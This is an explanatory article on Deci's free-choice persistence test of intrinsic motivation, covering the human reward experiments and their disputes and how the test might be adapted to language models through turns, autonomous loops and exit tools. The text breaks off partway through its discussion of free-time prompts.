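# Free-choice persistence as a test of intrinsic motivation in language models

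## What is the free-choice test?

The free-choice test is a method in psychology for judging, from behaviour alone, whether someone does an activity for its own sake. An experimenter gives a person a task, such as a puzzle, then ends the task, takes away any reward for it and leaves the person free to continue, do something else or do nothing. Free-choice persistence is how much of this free-choice period the person spends on the earlier activity, and psychologists infer more interest from greater persistence. The psychologist Edward Deci introduced the method in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971), and it became a standard tool in the study of human motivation. Researchers could in principle make the same measurement on a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, but nobody appears to have published the complete test on one.

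### Two reasons for mowing a lawn

Intrinsic motivation means doing an activity for its own sake. Extrinsic motivation means doing it for a separate result, such as money, praise or avoiding punishment. Deci's example was a boy who enjoys mowing lawns and then starts being paid for it. At first his motivation is intrinsic. Once he is paid, he has two reasons to mow, and an observer could not tell which one motivates him because the mowing looks the same either way.

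Extrinsic motivation need not feel like pressure. Ryan and Deci distinguish a person who feels pushed into acting from one who has willingly adopted an outside goal. A student who wants to become a doctor may gladly work through dull chemistry exercises, but her motivation is still extrinsic, because she would drop the exercises if they stopped leading to medicine. Motivation is intrinsic when the person would continue the activity even if it led to nothing else.

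Deci's formal definition is also negative. He wrote that a person is intrinsically motivated when there are "no apparent rewards except the activity itself". The word "apparent" makes the definition depend on what an observer can find, and an observer can overlook a reward. Deci left open whether such motivation is innate or learned, and his experiments assumed only that a person can have it at a given time.

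### Why psychologists wanted a behavioural measure

In the 1960s the dominant school in American psychology was behaviourism, which explained what people and animals do by the rewards and punishments that follow. *Beyond Reinforcement*, a history of Deci's experiments by Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, describes behaviour that this theory had trouble explaining. Animals explore and play without any visible reward, and some put up with pain or went without food and water for a chance to explore. In 1959 the psychologist Robert White proposed that such behaviour comes from a need to have an effect on one's surroundings. Richard de Charms added in 1968 that people want to feel that they are the origin of their own actions. He suspected that a reward could spoil this feeling by making the action seem to belong to whoever gives the reward.

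This suspicion led Deci to expect that people paid to solve puzzles would, once the payment stopped, solve them less than they had before it began. Psychologists now call this the undermining effect, a drop in free-choice persistence after an interesting activity has been rewarded and the reward withdrawn. The behaviourist account instead predicted that payment would increase puzzle-solving while it lasted, and that people would then drift back to their earlier level. Both accounts allowed that money works while it is on offer, so behaviour under payment could not decide between them. Deci needed to see what people did when nobody was paying them or had asked them to do anything.

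### The puzzle experiment

Deci's first experiment used 24 undergraduates in two groups of twelve. Each student came for three sessions on different days and worked on the Soma puzzle, a set of seven three-dimensional pieces that fit together into many shapes. The students tried to copy shapes from drawings, and some shapes were much harder than others. Deci chose the puzzle because he thought students would find it interesting.

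The first session was the same for everybody, with no mention of money. After a few puzzles, the experimenter made an excuse to leave for a few minutes and said the student could do more puzzles, read, or do anything else in the meantime. Zviran's *Monetary Reward Damages Intrinsic Drive*, a consultancy's summary of the experiment, lists copies of *Time*, *The New Yorker* and *Playboy* on the table besides the puzzle. The experimenter then watched from another room for eight minutes, through a one-way window the student didn't know about, and recorded how many seconds the student spent on the puzzle.

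In the second session, the experimenter offered one group a dollar for each puzzle solved. The other group did the same work and heard nothing about money. In the third session, neither group was paid, and the experimenter told the previously paid group that the budget had covered only one day of payment. Both sessions had an eight-minute break in the middle, with the same excuse and hidden timing as in the first.

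The main comparison was between the break in session one, which measured initial interest, and the break in session three, which measured interest after payment had ended. The break in session two could not measure the paid group's interest, because a student who expected a dollar for the next puzzle had a good reason to practise.

Zviran gives the average times in rounded minutes. Converted to seconds, out of a possible 480, they are:

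| Group | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid in session 2 | 210–240 | about 300 | 150–180 |
| Never paid | 210–240 | 210–240 | the same or slightly more |

To find the effect of the payment, Deci took the change in the paid group from session one to session three and compared it with the same change in the unpaid group. The second group is there because people may tire of a puzzle by the third day, or get better at it and like it more, whether or not anyone has paid them. Subtracting the unpaid group's change removes whatever both groups had in common. With the middle of each range, and no change in the unpaid group, the sum is:

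effect = (paid group: session 3 − session 1) − (unpaid group: session 3 − session 1)

effect = (165 − 225) − (225 − 225) = −60 seconds

On these figures, payment reduced puzzle-solving by about a minute, an eighth of the break. Because the figures are rounded, the paid group's drop could be anywhere from 30 to 90 seconds. Accounts of the unpaid group also differ. Ryan and colleagues report that its time fell too, though by less, while Zviran reports that it held steady or rose. If the paid group's drop was 60 seconds, the effect would be −45 seconds with a 15-second fall in the unpaid group and −75 with a 15-second rise. In both accounts, the paid group's time fell more.

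The difference may have been due to chance. Ryan and colleagues call it only "marginally significant", meaning that it fell just short of psychologists' usual cut-off. To meet that cut-off, a difference that large would have to turn up less than one time in twenty if the treatment did nothing. In a group of twelve, one student who reads *The New Yorker* for the whole eight minutes instead of doing the puzzle lowers the average by 40 seconds, so two such students would account for the whole effect. In his abstract, Deci writes cautiously that with money, intrinsic motivation "tended to decrease".

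There were other reasons for caution. Calder and Staw (1973), in *The Interaction of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, pointed out that the paid students had worked harder at the puzzle during the break in session two, so they may have been tired of it by session three. Losing the payment may itself have affected them, and the unpaid group never went through that. When Deci asked the students how interesting and enjoyable they found the puzzle, the two groups gave similar ratings, and the ratings did not change across sessions. If the money had reduced their interest, we would expect the paid students to report less of it. Either the questionnaire missed a real change or the break measured something other than enjoyment, and the experiment gives no way of telling which.

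Deci published two further experiments in the same paper. One repeated the laboratory design with another 24 students, but with praise in place of money. The experimenter told students that they had done very well or, if they failed, that the puzzle was very hard and they had been making good progress. Praise did not undermine free-choice persistence, which held steady across the sessions among the praised students and declined among the others. Deci's explanation was that people paid for each solution feel that someone else is controlling what they do, which weakens their interest, whereas people who are praised learn that they are good at it.

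The other experiment took place in the office of a college newspaper, where two teams of four students wrote headlines. One team received 50 cents a headline for three weeks. Deci timed the writing and found that the paid team hardly got faster after the payments stopped, while the unpaid team kept improving. This was not a free-choice test, since the students were doing assigned work and could not put it aside to read a magazine. Speed is also a doubtful sign of interest, because a person who loves writing headlines might spend longer on them. Calder and Staw did not count the experiment as evidence for either view, partly because half of the unpaid team had dropped out.

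These data are weak by the standards of today's journals, and Ryan and colleagues, who work in the research tradition that Deci founded, doubt that a leading journal would now accept them. But the method lasted, and later experimenters used the free-choice period with many other tasks and with children as well as adults. They argued at length over what their results meant.

### The reasoning behind the test

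The free-choice test infers interest by elimination. Most of the usual reasons people keep doing something come from outside the activity, such as pay, instructions, approval, or the fear of looking lazy. The experimenter removes as many of these as possible, times how long the person continues, and attributes any persistence to interest. The test doesn't detect interest directly, so the measured time can't distinguish interest from a hidden reason that the experimenter failed to remove.

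The test therefore depends on five conditions, which Ryan and colleagues list: participants are alone, nobody is observing them, they are free to choose, they have other things to do, and there is no explicit incentive to do the task. Each condition rules out a particular rival explanation for persistence.

The test has to offer other things to do because a bored person in an empty room will pick up almost anything. Deci's students could read magazines instead, so their time on the puzzle measured how much they preferred it to those magazines on that day. More tempting alternatives would have lowered everyone's score. A later experiment, *Diminished neural responses predict enhanced intrinsic motivation and sensitivity to external incentive*, offered the same kind of choice on a computer screen. After a set of word puzzles, participants had five minutes in which they could read a news site,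 clear the screen and wait for the experimenter, or do more word puzzles, switching as often as they liked. The experimenters scored the percentage of the time spent on puzzles. The option of clearing the screen is useful because it makes doing nothing a visible choice.

Participants are free to stop only if continuing is not part of the job. The experimenter's parting words were meant to make this clear, but the break came in the middle of the session, with more puzzles to follow, so a conscientious student might have used it to prepare. In experiments he published the following year, Deci moved the free-choice period to the end of the session.

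The third condition is that people believe they are unobserved and don't suspect that anyone hopes to find them at the puzzle. A student who guessed the purpose of the break could keep going to please the experimenter, or stop in order to look independent. This is why Deci's experimenter made an excuse for leaving, and why the students were observed through a one-way window the whole time. Even when the deception works, people can have reasons to continue other than interest in the puzzle. Later experimenters found that a person may go on with a puzzle alone in a room to protect their self-esteem.

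To show an undermining effect, an experiment must also use an activity that people find interesting to begin with, because otherwise they have no intrinsic motivation for a reward to reduce. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, a review of the psychological and economic research, describes how experimenters ensured this by choosing tasks that people already persisted at, or by choosing the people who showed the most interest beforehand. A researcher who only wants to know how much someone likes a puzzle can measure one free-choice period without offering a reward. The full design, which gives one group a reward and then withdraws it, and uses a second group for comparison, measures the narrower effect of the reward.

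### How a language model runs

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given a passage, it computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software picks one token based on those probabilities, adds it to the passage, and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of several paragraphs takes hundreds of these steps.

Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. After this, the model continues whatever text it is given, so the first lines of a recipe lead to a recipe. Post-training then makes the model a helpful assistant or agent. Developers give it examples of good replies and also have it produce its own, which people or automatic checks score. The training program adjusts the model's numbers to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Engineers call this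 score a reward, but it differs from Deci's dollars, which the students knew about and could look forward to. The score is a quantity used to adjust the model, and the model receives no such score in ordinary use after training.

A conversation with a model is one long text divided into turns, each of which is one message from the user or the model. The model ends its turn by producing a stop signal, a special token that the user does not see, and the software then stops running the model until another message comes in. When Deci left the room, the student was still there for eight minutes and had to do something with the time. But a model that has finished its turn is not waiting or getting bored, because no computation is going on, so a researcher has to construct a free-choice period for it.

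System prompts and autonomous loops can also affect what a model does when nobody seems to be directing it. A system prompt is text that an application's developer places before the conversation. It may give the model a role, rules or a goal, and the user often cannot see it. If it tells the model to be thorough or always offer a next step, the model may continue an activity long after it has met the user's request. An autonomous loop is a program that calls the model again each time the model finishes, so it runs without a user. Programmers use such loops for long jobs and usually also give the model tools, such as commands for searching the web or running code. A model in a loop can go on acting for hours, but its continued activity alone is not evidence of persistence because the program keeps restarting it.

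### Why the test is tempting for models

A researcher can ask people about their motives. Their answers are often mistaken, and the flat enjoyment ratings in Deci's experiment show that they can fail to match behaviour, but few would dismiss a friend's remark that she likes crosswords. The same remark from a language model is much weaker evidence. The model learned from text in which many people say what they enjoy and why, so it can produce a convincing sentence of this kind whether or not anything in it corresponds to enjoyment. Post-training then shapes how the model talks about itself. A developer can train it to deny having preferences or to speak warmly about its work, possibly without changing what it tends to do when it has a choice.

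Watching whether a model persists with a task by free choice is an improvement on asking it only if the researcher can also remove the other reasons for continuing, as Deci tried to do with his excuse and his magazines. This is because a model's actions come out of the same process as its statements. It picks up another puzzle by producing tokens, just as it produces the sentence "I enjoy puzzles", and training has shaped both. Actions and statements can still differ. A model that claims to love number puzzles might drop them as soon as the task is over, and one that disclaims all interest might keep choosing them over everything else on offer. The second model's persistence would need explaining, and a learned origin would not by itself rule out intrinsic motivation, since Deci's definition allowed for acquired motivation.

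## Does the test measure intrinsic motivation in people?

In Deci's small first experiment, payment seemed to reduce the time students chose to spend on the puzzle but not their enjoyment of it. Psychologists had to replicate this drop with other people and other tasks before they could say that the free-choice period measures interest. They also had to find out when people carry on with a task they are not enjoying.

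### Nursery children and felt-tip pens

In the best-known follow-up, *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward*, Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973) set out felt-tip pens during free play at a nursery school and picked 51 children who liked drawing with them. Later, each child drew for an adult in another room for a few minutes. The adult showed children in one group a "Good Player" certificate, with a gold star and a ribbon, and asked whether they would like to win one by drawing. Children in another group received the certificate as a surprise when they had finished. The rest received nothing.

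One to two weeks later, the pens were back in the classroom, and no certificates were offered. Observers behind a one-way mirror recorded how much of the free-play time each child spent drawing.

| Group | Share of free play spent drawing |
|---|---|
| Expected a certificate | 8.6% |
| Received a certificate as a surprise | 18.1% |
| No certificate | 16.7% |

Over an hour of play, that is about five minutes of drawing for the children who had expected a certificate and ten or eleven for the others. The children in the surprise group received the same certificate and drew as much as before, so getting a prize did not by itself reduce their interest. Interest fell among the children who had drawn in order to get the certificate. The delay also addresses one of Calder and Staw's objections to Deci's experiment, because a few minutes of drawing would not leave a child tired a week later.

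In some ways this was a better free-choice period than Deci's. The children had all their usual toys, and no experimenter had to invent a reason for leaving. But the children were not alone, and one might have picked up a pen because a friend did. Such influences add noise to all three groups, but they are unlikely to have halved the amount of drawing in only one group.

### What the pooled experiments found

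Over the next 25 years psychologists ran more than a hundred experiments on rewards and intrinsic motivation. Some found a drop after the reward and some did not, so researchers turned to meta-analysis, which combines many experiments into one average and gives more weight to the larger ones. To average seconds on a puzzle with percentages of playtime, they needed a common scale. The usual one is the effect size *d*:

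d = (average of rewarded group − average of unrewarded group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far people in a group typically are from the group's average. For example, in *Competitively Contingent Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation*, Vansteenkiste and Deci (2003) left 16 unpaid students alone for six minutes with some new puzzles and some magazines. The students spent an average of 205 seconds on the puzzles, with a standard deviation of 144 seconds. In that setting, a *d* of −0.40 would mean 58 fewer seconds on the puzzles.

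A *d* of −0.40 leaves a lot of overlap between the groups. If the times followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen unrewarded person would persist longer than a randomly chosen rewarded person in about 61% of pairs, compared with 50% if rewards had no effect. Real free-choice times follow a bell curve only loosely. The standard deviation of the 16 students' times was 144 seconds, but it would have been about 104 if the times had been spread evenly between zero and six minutes. Many of the students must therefore have spent nearly the whole break on the new puzzles or hardly any of it.

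In 1999, Deci, Koestner and Ryan published a meta-analysis of 128 studies. They separated rewards by what a person had to do to get them:

| Reward | Effect on free-choice persistence | Effect on self-reported interest |
|---|---|---|
| For working on the task | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| For finishing the task | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| For doing the task well | −0.28 | no reliable effect |
| Praise | +0.33 | +0.31 |

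Prizes and money tended to do more harm to children's motivation than to students', and praise tended to help children less.

The undermining effect therefore did not depend on Deci's 24 students. But the figures contain the same puzzle as his data, because rewards reduced persistence more than twice as much as they reduced stated interest. The more likely explanation is that rewards reduce persistence partly through something other than enjoyment. Another is that questionnaires are not sensitive enough to detect a real loss of interest, but praise raised persistence and stated interest by almost the same amount, so the questionnaires can evidently register a change of that size. The comparison is loose because different experiments contributed to different cells of the table.

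### The dispute over the average

Judy Cameron, David Pierce and Robert Eisenberger, who worked in the behaviourist tradition, combined many of the same experiments in the 1990s and concluded that rewards do harm only under narrow conditions. *Increasing Intrinsic Motivation Using Rewards*, by their student Banko (2007), explains their view. They accept that a prize or payment for merely doing an activity reduces both free-choice persistence and interest. But they hold that a reward for meeting a standard increases intrinsic motivation, whereas Deci, Koestner and Ryan found that such rewards reduced persistence by 0.28.

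Much of the disagreement comes from which experiments each side averaged together. Cameron and Pierce included tasks that people found dull, while Deci, Koestner and Ryan left them out of their main analysis. A reward tends to increase later persistence at a dull task, so combining dull tasks with interesting ones pulls the average effect towards zero. A school deciding whether to give prizes for spelling drills would want the dull tasks included, because so much schoolwork is dull. But the undermining effect is a claim about activities people already like, so leaving dull tasks out is the better way to test it.

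The result also depends on the comparison group. People who receive a reward for doing well also learn that they did well. If researchers compare them with people who heard nothing about their performance, this good news can offset any harm the money does to intrinsic motivation. To isolate the effect of the money, researchers must give the comparison group the same good news but no money.

Critics also objected that most experiments measured persistence once, for a few minutes, after a single rewarded session. The effect might be brief, or might disappear when rewards continue for weeks, as they do in schools and workplaces. The nursery study partly addresses this objection, since the drop lasted at least a week. Researchers have also found a drop after many rewarded sessions in a token economy, where children earn tokens and exchange them for prizes. Neither result shows that the effect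 lasts for months.

Banko tried to show that the effect of a reward depends on the setting. Students worked on puzzles that asked them to find differences between pictures, and some were paid $10 while others were paid nothing. Half of the students worked in a relaxed setting, with little supervision and a choice about doing the puzzles. The other half worked to deadlines under close supervision, while an authority figure repeatedly gave them orders. In the relaxed setting, the paid students spent more of the free-choice period on the puzzles than the unpaid students did, the reverse of the undermining effect. But when Banko repeated the experiment, the result for students paid merely to work on the puzzles did not replicate. A reward for reaching a set standard did better in the second experiment.

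*Moderating Effects of Individual Differences in Causality Orientation* (Jiang, Kusamoto and Tanaka, 2021) describes a more recent attempt to repeat Deci's design. In the experiment, 103 Japanese students worked on the same Soma puzzle in three rounds, with a five-minute break after each. In the second round, about half the students earned 100 yen, a little under a dollar, for every puzzle they solved. The payment had no significant effect on how long students spent on puzzles in the breaks. This is weak evidence against the undermining effect because the experiment was too small. With about fifty students in each group, a simple comparison has slightly less than an even chance of detecting an effect of −0.36, the pooled figure for rewards tied to finishing a task.

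The enjoyment ratings in this experiment are harder to explain. After payment, they fell among students who did not generally see themselves as acting by their own choice and held steady among those who did, while free-choice time stayed flat. In Deci's experiment, free-choice time fell but the ratings did not. If both measured the same interest equally well, we would expect them to move together more often.

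### Persisting to save face

An experimenter can end a payment by announcing that the money has run out, but as Vansteenkiste and Deci point out, there is no comparable way to end a person's worry about being bad at puzzles. Someone who has come to feel that a puzzle measures their worth still feels that way in the free-choice period, and may keep working to prove themselves. Timing how long people work can't distinguish this ego-involved persistence from interest.

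Ryan, Koestner and Deci ran three experiments on free-choice persistence in 1991. They made some participants ego-involved, meaning that their self-esteem depended on doing well, and had the others concentrate on the task. In the first experiment, participants heard that they had done well, and the ego-involved ones then persisted less than the others. In the second, the feedback did not confirm that they had done well, and the ego-involved ones persisted more. In the third, some participants received praise and others received no feedback. The ego-involved participants again tended to persist less than the others after praise and more without feedback.

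The reversal makes sense if ego-involved people are trying to settle a doubt about themselves. Praise settles it, so they can stop working on the puzzle, whereas people who get no praise still have something to prove. But a researcher who had only the times from the second experiment would have concluded that making people anxious about their ability increases their enjoyment of puzzles.

Ryan, Koestner and Deci tried to tell the two motives apart by comparing the time people spent on the activity with the interest they reported. If people persist because they are interested, those who continue longest should also report the most interest. The researchers found this correlation in the groups where they expected intrinsic motivation, but found no clear relation in the groups where they expected ego-involved persistence. The method can't show whether a particular person was interested or ego-involved,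 because each person supplies only one time and one rating, and a correlation has to be calculated across a group.

Reeve and Deci suggested a way round this in 1996. They split each person's free-choice time into time spent on new puzzles and time spent on puzzles the person had already attempted. They reasoned that someone who enjoys puzzles should want a new one, while someone who feels humiliated should go back to the puzzles that went badly.

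Vansteenkiste and Deci used this division to study people who lose. In nearly all earlier reward experiments, everyone in the rewarded group got the reward, whereas prizes outside the laboratory usually have losers. The researchers gave 80 students four puzzles to solve. Sixteen worked alone and simply did their best. The other 64 believed they were racing a student in the next room for $3, but there was no such student. The experimenter announced scripted results over an intercom, so that 16 students won and 48 lost.

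The losers were in three groups of 16. The first group heard only that they had lost. The second also heard that by solving at least three puzzles they had done better than 70 per cent of earlier participants. The third heard the same and was promised $3 for reaching that standard. Then the experimenter left for six minutes, supposedly to fetch a questionnaire. Two new puzzles, the four old ones and some magazines were on the table.

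| Group | Seconds on new puzzles | Seconds on old puzzles | Enjoyment (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked alone | 205 | 18 | 5.3 |
| Won | 217 | 7 | 5.3 |
| Lost | 95 | 28 | 4.6 |
| Lost, but praised | 200 | 34 | 5.4 |
| Lost, but praised and paid | 66 | 78 | 5.2 |

Losing reduced both interest in new puzzles and reported enjoyment, and praise restored both. Behaviour and self-report agree except in the comparison between the last two rows. The paid losers spent a third as long on new puzzles as the losers who were only praised (*d* ≈ −1.0), but the two groups' enjoyment ratings did not differ significantly.

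The results for paid losers also show how the dispute over comparison groups arises. Paid losers spent 133 seconds less on new puzzles than unpaid losers who heard the same praise, a large undermining effect. They spent only 29 seconds less than losers who got neither praise nor money, and that difference could easily be chance. A reviewer who used the second comparison would find no harm from the reward.

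These students spent more than half of their puzzle time on old puzzles. Their total time alone would have hidden this and made them look slightly more interested than the losers who got nothing. Across all three losing groups, students averaged 47 seconds on old puzzles, compared with 12 seconds among the winners and those who had worked alone. This pattern would be expected from ego-involved persistence, but the paid group accounts for much of the difference, and Vansteenkiste and Deci had not predicted that it would stand out.

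Separating time on old puzzles from time on new ones is still an imperfect guide to motive. A curious student may return to an old puzzle to look for a neater solution, and a humiliated student may try a new one to prove they can solve it. To support their method, Vansteenkiste and Deci report that enjoyment had a correlation of 0.23 with time on new puzzles, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, but only 0.05 with time on old ones. But with 80 students, a difference that small can easily arise by chance.

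They also tried the 1991 method on the same students. Total time and enjoyment correlated at 0.34 among winners and those who had worked alone, and at 0.16 among losers. The difference is in the predicted direction but could easily be due to chance. Both methods rest on sensible reasoning, but this experiment was too small to show that either reliably separates interest from wounded pride.

### The pull of an unfinished task

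People also return to a task because they have not finished it. In 1928 Maria Ovsiankina, who was working with the psychologist Kurt Lewin, reported that people whose tasks she interrupted tended to resume them unprompted when they later had the chance. Psychologists call this the Ovsiankina effect. Lewin thought that intending to do something creates a tension that lasts until the person does it. In *Interruption, recall and resumption* (2025), Ghibellini and Meier pooled the research, including 21 publications on resumption, and found that people generally tend to resume interrupted tasks. They found no support for the better-known Zeigarnik effect, in which people remember unfinished tasks better than finished ones.

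The tendency to return to an interrupted task can be strong. In a 2020 computer experiment by Birk and colleagues, a message told participants to wait 60 seconds because of a network problem, but they could dismiss it and carry on with what they were doing. They reliably did so. Offering a good magazine may not prevent this, since people in a 1933 study by Mahler went back to interrupted tasks even when they had interesting alternatives.

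Whether resuming an interrupted task counts as intrinsic motivation depends on what the person wants. Nobody is paying them to finish, and people resume attractive tasks more often than unattractive ones, which suggests that interest plays a part. But a person may also finish a puzzle to be rid of it. Liberman and colleagues found in 1999 that people were more likely to resume an interrupted task, rather than take up a substitute, when failing to complete it would lose them points than when completing it would gain them points. The desire to avoid a loss, which is an extrinsic reason, strengthened their tendency to resume.

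In 1986, Reeve and colleagues measured whether people resumed an interrupted puzzle and, separately, how long they stayed with the activity after that. Good news about their performance increased both, but had more effect on how long they stayed. Some participants also kept doing puzzles after completing the ones they had been given. That is better evidence of interest than resumption is, because they had nothing left to finish. A free-choice experiment can collect this evidence by letting people finish before the break and leaving new puzzles on the table.

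Even in the undermining effect, a loss of interest in a task can be confused with a weaker urge to finish it. McGraw and Fiala found in 1982 that people who expected payment for taking part were noticeably less likely to resume an interrupted task. So if people are paid, stopped halfway through a puzzle and then spend less time on it, the payment may have weakened their interest in puzzles or only their urge to finish that one. Comparing them with an unpaid group does not separate the two explanations, because the payment may have changed the urge to finish.

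The same problem affects the old puzzles in Vansteenkiste and Deci's experiment. Each puzzle had a four-minute limit, so a student could reach the break with one unsolved and return to it out of wounded pride or a wish to finish it. The five groups spent about the same time on their puzzles, so having more left to finish is unlikely to explain why the losers returned more often.

### Boredom and suspicion

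A person may also return to a task out of boredom. Ghibellini and Meier describe a 1969 experiment by Malerstein that included patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe loss of memory. He interrupted a puzzle with another task and then left each person alone. Some patients went back to the puzzle even though they could not remember having started it. They may just have been bored during the 20-minute wait, and Malerstein thought that his manner or a chance remark might also have encouraged them, so the result doesn't establish that the urge to finish survives without memory.

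Boredom distorts the results less when researchers compare two groups, because everybody has the same dull magazines and the same length of wait. It matters much more when they measure a single group's interest. Researchers can also learn more from the alternatives they offer. Banko let students choose other kinds of puzzle as well as magazines and timed each activity separately, which distinguished students who liked puzzles in general from those who liked that particular task.

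Experimenters' excuses for leaving the room vary in how well they keep people from suspecting that they are being watched. Before the last break, Jiang and colleagues told their students they were leaving to fetch a questionnaire about "task persistence and interest in other puzzles", and left them with a book of further puzzles. A student could have guessed from this what the break was for. Vansteenkiste and Deci's students had spent the session hearing an unseen experimenter announce results from the next room, so they had some reason to wonder whether he could still see them.

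It is hard to say how much the results change when people suspect they are being watched. Banko varied how closely the experimenter watched, but only together with deadlines and orders, and only while students worked on the assigned puzzles. Those experiments cannot show the effect of being watched by itself, or what people do when they suspect that someone is watching them during the break.

### How closely time and enjoyment agree

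Free-choice persistence was a weak gauge of individual enjoyment among Vansteenkiste and Deci's 80 students. Total time on puzzles and reported enjoyment correlated at 0.25, so the two measures shared about 6 per cent of their variation (the square of the correlation). If we picked two of these students at random and guessed that the one who had spent longer on the puzzles would report more enjoyment, we would be right about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

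Some of this weakness must come from the measurements. The enjoyment score combined answers to seven questions, and those answers agreed closely with one another, so the score was fairly reliable. The time came from a single six-minute break, when a good magazine article could make a keen student look indifferent. Time averaged over several breaks on different days would probably agree better with the questionnaire.

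Vansteenkiste and Deci think that the two measures also have different causes. In their data, students who felt more competent at the puzzles enjoyed them more, with a correlation of 0.56, but did not spend reliably longer on new ones. They argue that feeling competent is enough to make people enjoy an activity, but that people return to it unprompted only if they also feel that nobody is controlling them. Being paid for doing well makes people feel both competent and controlled, so it should reduce persistence but not enjoyment. This happened to the paid losers and, in the 1999 meta-analysis, to people rewarded for good performance.

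This explanation fits the results, but it makes enjoyment harder to use as a check on persistence. Ryan, Koestner and Deci treated persistence as intrinsic when it rose and fell with reported interest. If payment can reduce persistence without affecting enjoyment, a mismatch between the two does not always mean that people are persisting for some other reason. The two ideas don't strictly contradict each other, because payment could shorten everyone's time while the students who enjoyed the puzzles most still persisted longest. But a rating taken after the break can only support a conclusion about why someone persisted, not prove it, and what the person has just been doing may affect the rating.

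The free-choice period is therefore a reasonable way to compare groups, but a poor way to judge an individual. In a large enough group, differences in mood, boredom and taste in magazines mostly average out, and the pooled effects of rewards and praise are too consistent to dismiss as noise. But the averaging works only if the experimenter's treatment doesn't change people's other reasons for persisting. Losing a competition, for example, lowers people's interest in puzzles but also makes them want to prove their ability.

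## What would a free-choice period be for a language model?

A language model does nothing between turns, so a researcher who wants to give it free time has to send it some input, and that input becomes part of the text the model continues. This causes most of the difficulty in adapting Deci's test.

### Counterparts for the parts of the human design

| Human experiment | Nearest counterpart for a model | What is missing |
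|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | A text task with a steady supply of new items | Very little |
| Payment | A promise of points, praise or a preferred task | Evidence that models work for such things |
| Announced end | A message that the task is complete | The old instructions may still be in the text |
| Experimenter leaves the room | A program restarts the model, with no user present | A stretch of time in which nothing prompts the model |
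| Magazines | Other activities and tools | Very little |
| Freedom to stop | An exit action, a tool or command with which the model can end the session itself | Any cost to doing nothing |
| Hidden timing | A log of everything the model writes | Good reason to think nobody is watching |

The activity is the easiest part to carry over. Riddles, number puzzles and short programs would all work, as long as the model finishes every assigned one before the free period starts. The free period has to follow the task in the same conversation. Unlike a student, who remembers the puzzle after the experimenter leaves, a model in a new conversation has no record of the earlier activity and so nothing to persist with.

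Because the model depends on this text, researchers can do something Deci could not, which is to delete the original instructions before the free period and keep the finished puzzles. The model then has no record that anyone asked for them. If the instructions stay in, the model processes them again at every step, and they can still influence what it does after it is told that the task is over.

Payment has no good counterpart for a language model. A researcher can promise a model ten points for each puzzle, but the model has nothing to spend them on, and the promise may not affect its work. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) mentions an attempt by Zhou and Ackerman to use models' own preferences as incentives for better work, which had no reliable effect. The score used in post-training does change behaviour, but it leaves the model with a new habit, so stopping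 the training is quite different from no longer paying a student. A researcher who only wants to measure persistence can leave rewards out and remove only the instruction to do the task.

Unlike a person, a model that stops has no time to fill, so boredom with waiting can't explain why it persists. But it can't stop without producing output, either a stop signal or a call to the exit action.

### Four ways to build the period

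The simplest set-up is to ask a model for five riddles and see whether it writes a sixth before closing its turn. Researchers who can see the model's probabilities don't even have to wait, because they can read off how likely it is to stop at that point. If the chance of stopping after each riddle is always *p*, then:

expected number of extra riddles = (1 − *p*) / *p*

With a stopping chance of 0.8, the model would write an average of 0.25 extra riddles, and with a chance of 0.5 it would write one. This is more precise than any measurement of a student's inclination to continue, but nobody has told the model that the task is over, and it has nothing else to choose from. The model might write a sixth riddle out of a trained habit of giving generous answers, or because it miscounted. The set-up measures how far a model overruns a request, which is at best useful to know before running a proper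 free-choice test.

A researcher can instead wait for the model to finish and then send an empty message, a full stop or a remark such as "That's everything, thanks." The task has ended, but post-training has taught the model to answer messages. An empty message after five riddles could easily be a request for a sixth, and a person might take it that way too, whereas thanks invite a polite goodbye. This set-up can't measure whether the model would have continued without a message, but it can measure what the model tends to do when it is unclear what the user wants, if the researcher tries several wordings and reports the results for each separately.

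An autonomous loop removes the user and gives the model many steps instead of one. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models in such a loop, three times each. Each run lasted exactly ten cycles, and the model could not end it early. The model could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who replied but did not start conversations.

A model in a loop without an exit does not choose to continue. In Szeider's loop, a model that announced in the fourth cycle that it had finished would still have had six cycles to fill. Its choice of project can still be informative, because it could drop one project for another at any point. But the loop also encouraged the model to stay with a project. Each cycle's output became the next cycle's input, through a template for reflection and planning, so a model that had written a plan in one cycle started the next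 with that plan in front of it.

Another feature could discourage persistence. The program compared the model's reflections across cycles and advised the model when they became too similar. Szeider notes that this rarely happened within ten cycles. In a test of persistence, though, such advice would be like Deci coming back into the room to remark that the student was still on the same puzzle.

The set-up closest to Deci's room is a session with several activities and a way to exit. Wang and colleagues gave each of 20 models 20 sessions in a fresh computing environment, where it could run commands, search the web, open web pages or end the session with a "done" tool. They recorded whether the model used that tool or reached the ten-turn limit. This set-up shows whether a model continues, switches activities or leaves, and when, but the record alone isn't enough to determine why.

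Both studies measured default behaviour, which is what a model does when its instructions leave the choice open. Neither is a free-choice test, because neither gave the model an activity before the free period. To measure persistence in a session like Wang and colleagues', a researcher would first have the model complete some puzzles, then tell it the task was over and offer more puzzles alongside web access and the option to exit.

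The researcher would also have to check that the model can use every option available to it. Some weaker models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, were often confused by the tools and quit early, so counting those exits as a loss of interest would be a mistake.

The order of the options should also be random. If a free-choice session always listed the earlier activity first, a model biased towards the first option could appear to persist with that activity. In a separate part of their study, Wang and colleagues used forced choice, in which the model must pick one of the tasks offered. Llama 3.3 70B was so biased towards whichever work task came first that it would have picked the first of two equally attractive tasks about 257 times as often as the second. Most of the other models had much smaller biases.

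### Why "do what you want" is an instruction

Wang and colleagues opened their sessions with the words "You have some free time. Do whatever you'd like". Szeider's prompt included "You have no external task and can do what you want", which Szeider accurately calls a "simple instruction". Post-training makes a model produce a fitting response to the text it is given, so even a model with no interests could respond to an offer of free time with something that looks like a use of it, such as an essay on silence or a small art project.

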